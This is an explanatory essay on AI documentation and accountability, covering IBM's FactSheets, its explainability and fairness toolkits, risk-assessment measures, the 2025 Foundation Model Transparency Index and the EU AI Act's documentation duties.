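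Language models can also write explanations of other models' decisions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) describes experiments with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions and sometimes a few examples but no further training. A language model could word an explanation differently for an applicant and a statistician, which might spare a company much of the writing that TED requires. But the language model did not make the credit decision, so the bank would have just as much reason to check its explanation.

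### AI Explainability 360

IBM released TED as one of eight explanation methods in AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which Hind co-wrote, provides a taxonomy to help people choose among the methods. The taxonomy is a series of questions. The first is whether the user wants to understand the data or the model. If it is the model, the next questions are whether she wants to understand one prediction or the model's behaviour as a whole, and whether the model is simple enough to read directly or needs a separate method to explain it afterwards.

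In one example, a bank uses a model to recommend whether to approve loans. A loan officer wants to check the recommendation to approve Alice, so a method called ProtoDash finds similar applicants whose loans were also approved. If earlier officers recorded their reasons, he could use TED instead. For Bob, whose application failed, the Contrastive Explanations Method looks for small changes to his profile that would have altered the result. A bank executive wants to know whether the model is sensible overall. She could use ProfWeight, which uses a complex neural network to improve a simpler model that she can understand.

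The toolkit also includes two measures of explanation quality. The faithfulness measure applies to explanations that rank features by importance. The software replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value, records the model's confidence in its original answer, and then restores the feature. If the explanation is good, confidence should fall furthest when the software replaces the most important features. The score is

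φ = −ρ(θ, p)

where θ is the list of importance scores, p is the list of resulting confidence levels, and ρ is the correlation between them. A higher score is better. The other measure, monotonicity, starts with neutral values and adds the real ones back, beginning with the least important, to see whether confidence keeps rising.

The user has to choose the neutral value. Black is a natural choice for a pixel, but a neutral income is harder to define. These measures also can't assess a TED explanation such as "loan information is not trustworthy", because it does not rank features. The toolkit therefore has no direct test for the main objection to Hind's method.

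### AI Fairness 360

AI Fairness 360, released a year earlier, is a toolkit for finding and reducing bias. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, with Hind again among the authors, describe 71 measures and nine methods of correction. Two of the simplest measures compare how often different groups receive a good outcome. Suppose a bank approves 30% of its younger applicants and 50% of its older ones:

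- Disparate impact is the ratio of the two rates: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Equal treatment would give 1.
- Statistical parity difference is the gap between them: 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Equal treatment would give 0.

The gap might exist because the bank is prejudiced against young people or because fewer of them can repay, and neither number can distinguish between these causes. Another measure, equal opportunity difference, compares approval rates only among people who would repay, but a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

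Whether a system is judged fair can depend on which measure of fairness is used. Bellamy and colleagues cite a public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, whose software predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They see it as a disagreement about which measure was right. The toolkit therefore offers many measures, but someone who knows the subject still has to choose among them.

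The corrections work at different stages:

- **Before training**, reweighing changes how much each example counts, according to its group and outcome. In one demonstration on American census data, women were about 20 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income. Reweighing reduced the gap to about one point in data held back for testing.
- **During training**, adversarial debiasing pits the classifier against a second model that tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's predictions. The classifier learns to be accurate while making that guess harder.
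- **After training**, reject option classification changes the decisions about which the model is least certain. It gives good outcomes to members of the disadvantaged group and bad ones to members of the advantaged group.

Bellamy and colleagues compared the corrections on three datasets, using 25 random divisions of the data. On the census data, with race as the group, reweighing made predictions fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also made them much fairer, but accuracy fell significantly. A developer who buys an AI service may be unable to use reweighing, because it requires access to the training data. A lender would also need legal advice before changing people's results according to their group.

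The fairness scores varied much more than accuracy across different splits of the data, especially in a credit dataset with only 1,000 records. A supplier that reports one fairness score from one small test in its FactSheet could therefore unintentionally mislead readers.

Early mock-ups of the toolkit's online demonstration had visitors choose a dataset, the groups to compare and the measures. These choices overwhelmed even people who knew about AI, so the designers cut the first step to a choice among three datasets.

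### Are the toolkits still active?

LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI, accepted both toolkits as early-stage "incubation" projects, along with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. By 2024, LF AI had promoted the robustness toolbox to "graduate" status but still listed the other two as incubating.

People can still download and use both, but development has slowed. As of February 2025, RepositoryStats listed AI Fairness 360's latest release as April 2024. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed that 2,641 users had bookmarked the project with a star, but that nobody had updated its code for more than a year.

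AI Explainability 360 has grown well beyond its original eight methods and now handles data that change over time. In May 2026 it was still at version 0.3.0, according to its page on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software (*AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*). TED and ProtoDash run on Python 3.10, but the methods for Bob and the bank executive require Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021.

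## Should AI documentation be voluntary, and what can it fail to show?

IBM's toolkits are free and the FactSheet questions are public, but a supplier can ignore both. In 2019, Arnold and colleagues thought FactSheets should be voluntary at first, because suppliers and customers still needed time to discuss and agree on what one should contain, and because suppliers should be free to innovate. They argued that compulsory outside checks suit a mature industry that is confident its requirements track safety, but might hold back development in a young industry for no good reason.

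They expected customers to push suppliers to publish FactSheets instead. A supplier with a FactSheet would win business from one without, competitors would copy it, and FactSheets could become as hard to avoid as Energy Star labels. A company that built its service from other firms' models would also press those firms for information, much as retailers do with their suppliers.

Outside certification might come later, but "probably only" for the highest-stakes applications, regulated business processes, enterprise applications and the public sector. That is a long list of exceptions, and "enterprise applications" alone could cover much of what IBM sells.

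### The market for lemons

The economic argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", which is about markets where sellers know more than buyers. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car.

Suppose half the transcription services on the market are good and worth $100 a month to a clinic, and half are bad and worth $40. The clinic can't tell them apart, so it will pay no more than the average, $70. If a good service costs $80 a month to run, its supplier leaves the market. Only bad services remain, and the clinic will now pay at most $40. The clinic and the good supplier would both have gained from a deal at $90, but the supplier had no way to prove that its service was good.

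Good suppliers could use FactSheets as proof of the quality of their AI. Once these suppliers publish them, customers may start to treat a missing FactSheet as a bad sign, which gives mediocre suppliers a reason to publish as well.

This works only if buyers can understand and believe what they read. It also assumes that the buyer suffers when the product is bad. A clinic will probably notice poor transcripts, but a bank might never notice that its model rejects young people who would have repaid their loans. Those applicants bear much of the harm but are not the supplier's customers, so the lemons argument gives little reason to expect the market to protect them.

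### Can buyers check what suppliers tell them?

Arnold and colleagues hoped that standard tests, which buyers could repeat, would keep suppliers from choosing tests that make their products look good. For a transcription service, a standard could specify the recordings, how to count errors, and the groups of speakers for which the supplier must report separate results. A clinic considering the service could then run it on the same recordings to check the reported error rate.

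This would catch invented figures and make it harder for suppliers to pick convenient conditions, which would reduce the need for outside testers but not remove it. The same paper argues that businesses need FactSheets partly because many lack the expertise to evaluate AI services, so many would struggle to repeat the tests. A supplier could also train its model on the standard recordings. A standards body could prevent this by keeping some recordings secret, but then buyers couldn't run the whole test, and somebody independent would have to do it for them.

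Arnold and colleagues admit that a FactSheet can't stop a customer from using a service for the wrong purpose. They suggest the FactSheet could form the basis of a service agreement, which would at least put the intended use in a contract.

They also mention, but do not directly answer, an objection from Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, that self-regulation should not stand in the way of legislation. Their worry about stifling a young industry is a reason not to force suppliers to pay for outside testing, but a much weaker reason not to make them disclose the results of their own tests. One of their own comparisons shows that a government can require a document without requiring a certificate. American law requires an environmental impact statement before large construction projects, to inform federal agencies and the public of the good and bad effects.

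### Models that arrive without records

A company that buys a model, or acquires the firm that made it, may find that there is no documentation and that nobody can explain how the developers built it. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) propose measuring the finished model, as a home inspector examines a house without knowing its history. The tester must at least be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Access to the training data would allow more thorough tests.

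They list five risks:

| Risk | What could go wrong | What a tester could do |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and uncertainty | A credit model misjudges applicants unlike those in its training data | Compare accuracy across types of applicant, or create difficult test cases |
| Fairness | The model treats one group worse for no relevant reason | Compare results across groups |
| Privacy | Someone with access to the model works out personal details from its training data | Try known attacks |
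| Adversarial robustness | An attacker changes an input slightly to get a different answer | Try such changes |
| Explainability | A loan officer can't tell when to overrule the model | Check its explanations, though good measures are lacking |

The authors say that measures already exist for these risks, but concede that the field still needs ways to assess explainability, especially for the people who receive the explanations.

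The five are also the main concerns of Hind's work on FactSheets and toolkits, and a later paper he co-wrote adds misinformation. The list doesn't include AI systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Its authors call it incomplete, so the omission doesn't show what Hind thinks about catastrophic risks.

In their view, a good measure has five properties. It gives the same result whoever runs the test, and it measures what it is supposed to measure. A difference between two models' scores reflects a meaningful difference in risk. The measure works on different types of model, and the score improves when the model does.

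Fairness shows how hard it can be to choose one. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 fairness measures, and two perfectly respectable ones can disagree. Take the bank from the AI Fairness 360 example, which approved 30% of younger applicants and 50% of older ones. Suppose its model predicts repayment perfectly, and these are exactly the people who would repay:

- The equal opportunity difference is 0, because the bank approves everyone in both groups who would repay. By this measure the model is fair.
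- Disparate impact is still 0.6. A well-known American rule of thumb looks for at least 0.8, so by this measure the model has a problem.

To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to lend to younger people who would default or turn away older people who would repay. Both calculations are correct. More testing can't settle which measure the bank should use, because that depends on what the bank owes each group.

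Even after choosing a measure, someone has to decide what score is good enough. The paper cites a New York City law that requires independent auditors to check hiring software for bias and requires employers to publish the results, but the law sets no passing score.

Piorkowski and colleagues expect people to want one overall grade for a model, and warn that it could hide important details. It might also prevent fair comparisons, because different models' grades could cover different things. For example, fairness between groups of people matters for a hiring model but not for one that finds faults in manufactured parts.

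In 2022 they wrote that suitable measures existed and that the next step was to put them into practice. Progress since then looks modest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time did not exist. It also found that developers of the most capable models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI.

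More basically, testing can show how often a model makes mistakes, but not whether the people whose data trained it agreed to that use. So Piorkowski and colleagues present their tests as a supplement to records of how developers built a model.

### The case for compulsory documentation

By 2024, Hind had co-written a paper that took a stronger position. In it, Chmielinski and colleagues call for documentation to be compulsory for anyone who creates, uses or sells a dataset, a model or an AI system. Hind was the only one of the thirteen authors from IBM, so the paper doesn't show how much his own view had changed. It may not have changed much, since the 2019 paper had proposed that FactSheets be voluntary only at first.

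The paper's name, CLeAR, stands for the principles that documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. For example, a hospital choosing between two models that screen scans for cancer would need documentation that lets it compare them.

- **Comparable:** Both documents report the same things in the same way. For these models, the main figure might be sensitivity, the share of cancers a model finds. For a spam filter, overall accuracy could be more useful.
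- **Legible:** The intended readers can understand the documents, which openly state what the developers don't know.
- **Actionable:** The documents contain enough detail for a decision. A data scientist may need test results, while a compliance officer needs to know about licences and where the data came from.
- **Robust:** Somebody keeps the documents up to date, and has the time and money to do it.

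These principles often conflict. If the two developers use an identical form, the hospital can compare their models easily, but the form may leave out something important about one of them. If they include every detail, the document may suit the data scientist but confuse everyone else. The paper suggests writing different versions, or one document with a summary followed by technical material, although this makes it more work to keep everything current.

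Chmielinski and colleagues would also let developers withhold personal data, trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. They expect regulation to determine what a company must disclose and what it may withhold. This would differ from the FactSheet procedure, in which the supplier decides when to answer "Proprietary."

They also suggest that when documentation is missing, inaccurate or misleading, an organisation could have a person review the system's decisions, or take the system offline, until somebody fixes the problem. In the voluntary scheme, a dissatisfied customer's main remedy was to buy from someone else. The authors still describe documentation as "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability.

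### What companies disclosed in 2025

The 2019 paper predicted that the market would encourage disclosure. The best available check on that prediction is an annual study of companies that make foundation models, which are large models that people adapt for many purposes. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Thirty-four of the points concerned the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concerned the model itself, and 36 concerned its use and effects.

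Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled the other six from public information, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

The average final score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 items were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made some items stricter. The mix of companies also changed. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

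IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer came second with 72, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. It was also one of only two to disclose what its model cost to build, which it put at about $10 million.

Hind should not be credited with this score. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored higher if they sold mainly to other businesses or wrote their own reports, and IBM did both. The score also measures openness, not safety. A company could earn some points by explaining that it lacked a piece of information and naming the firm that had it.

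The results give the market argument some support. The four companies that sold mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sold to both businesses and consumers. Arnold and colleagues would have predicted this, since business customers have more use for technical information and more power to demand it. But four companies is a small group, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Another company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses.

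The index also provides strong evidence that suppliers choose what to reveal. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas reporting risks may make a company easier to sue. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data. On many of these subjects, the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

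Buyers could rarely repeat the tests, either. Two companies released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so buyers could not rule out that a model had been trained on the answers.

### Disclosure for whom?

Companies could publish much more and still not help most people. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Among the builders, 53% said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and only 28% of the users.

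Only 32% of users knew of or had used model cards, compared with 76% of builders. Users most wanted help judging a particular answer, such as its sources and how confident the system was. A FactSheet describes a service in general, so it could show how often a chatbot gets medical questions wrong but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

Some of the information in a FactSheet would still be useful to these users if they saw it at the right moment. Smith and colleagues asked people to choose the three features they would find most useful in different situations. For a low-stakes task, 12% of users picked information about what the system should not be used for, compared with 44% for a health question. Suppliers are already asked to list unsuitable uses in a FactSheet, and a chatbot could show the relevant one next to its answer.

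The survey has weaknesses. The researchers recruited many of the policymakers through personal contacts. They also asked people whether they thought a feature was available, but didn't check whether it was. Someone who has never looked for a privacy setting may report that it doesn't exist. Still, if most users can't find a disclosure, it does little to inform them.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make a similar argument about company reports in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and researchers about safety, and no single report will satisfy them all. Both writers have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own recommendations for disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope's. But their advice matches what Hind and his colleagues learned from developers,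 which was to find out who the readers are before writing the questions.

### What European law requires

The European Union has made some documentation compulsory. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market (Article 11), give instructions to the organisations that will use it (Article 13), and sign a declaration that it conforms to the law (Article 47). High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

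Providers of most of these stand-alone systems check their own compliance, although some biometric systems need an outside assessor. This closely resembles a compulsory supplier's declaration. The documentation rules are stricter than what Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2019, but outside certification is required less often than they thought might eventually be needed for the highest-stakes systems.

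The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The Act also gives systems already on the market a grace period. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the amendment clarifies which systems qualify.

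Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must publish a summary of their training data, which was among the subjects that companies in the Transparency Index were most secretive about. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little other public disclosure from these developers. Its code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing the rest of their documentation.
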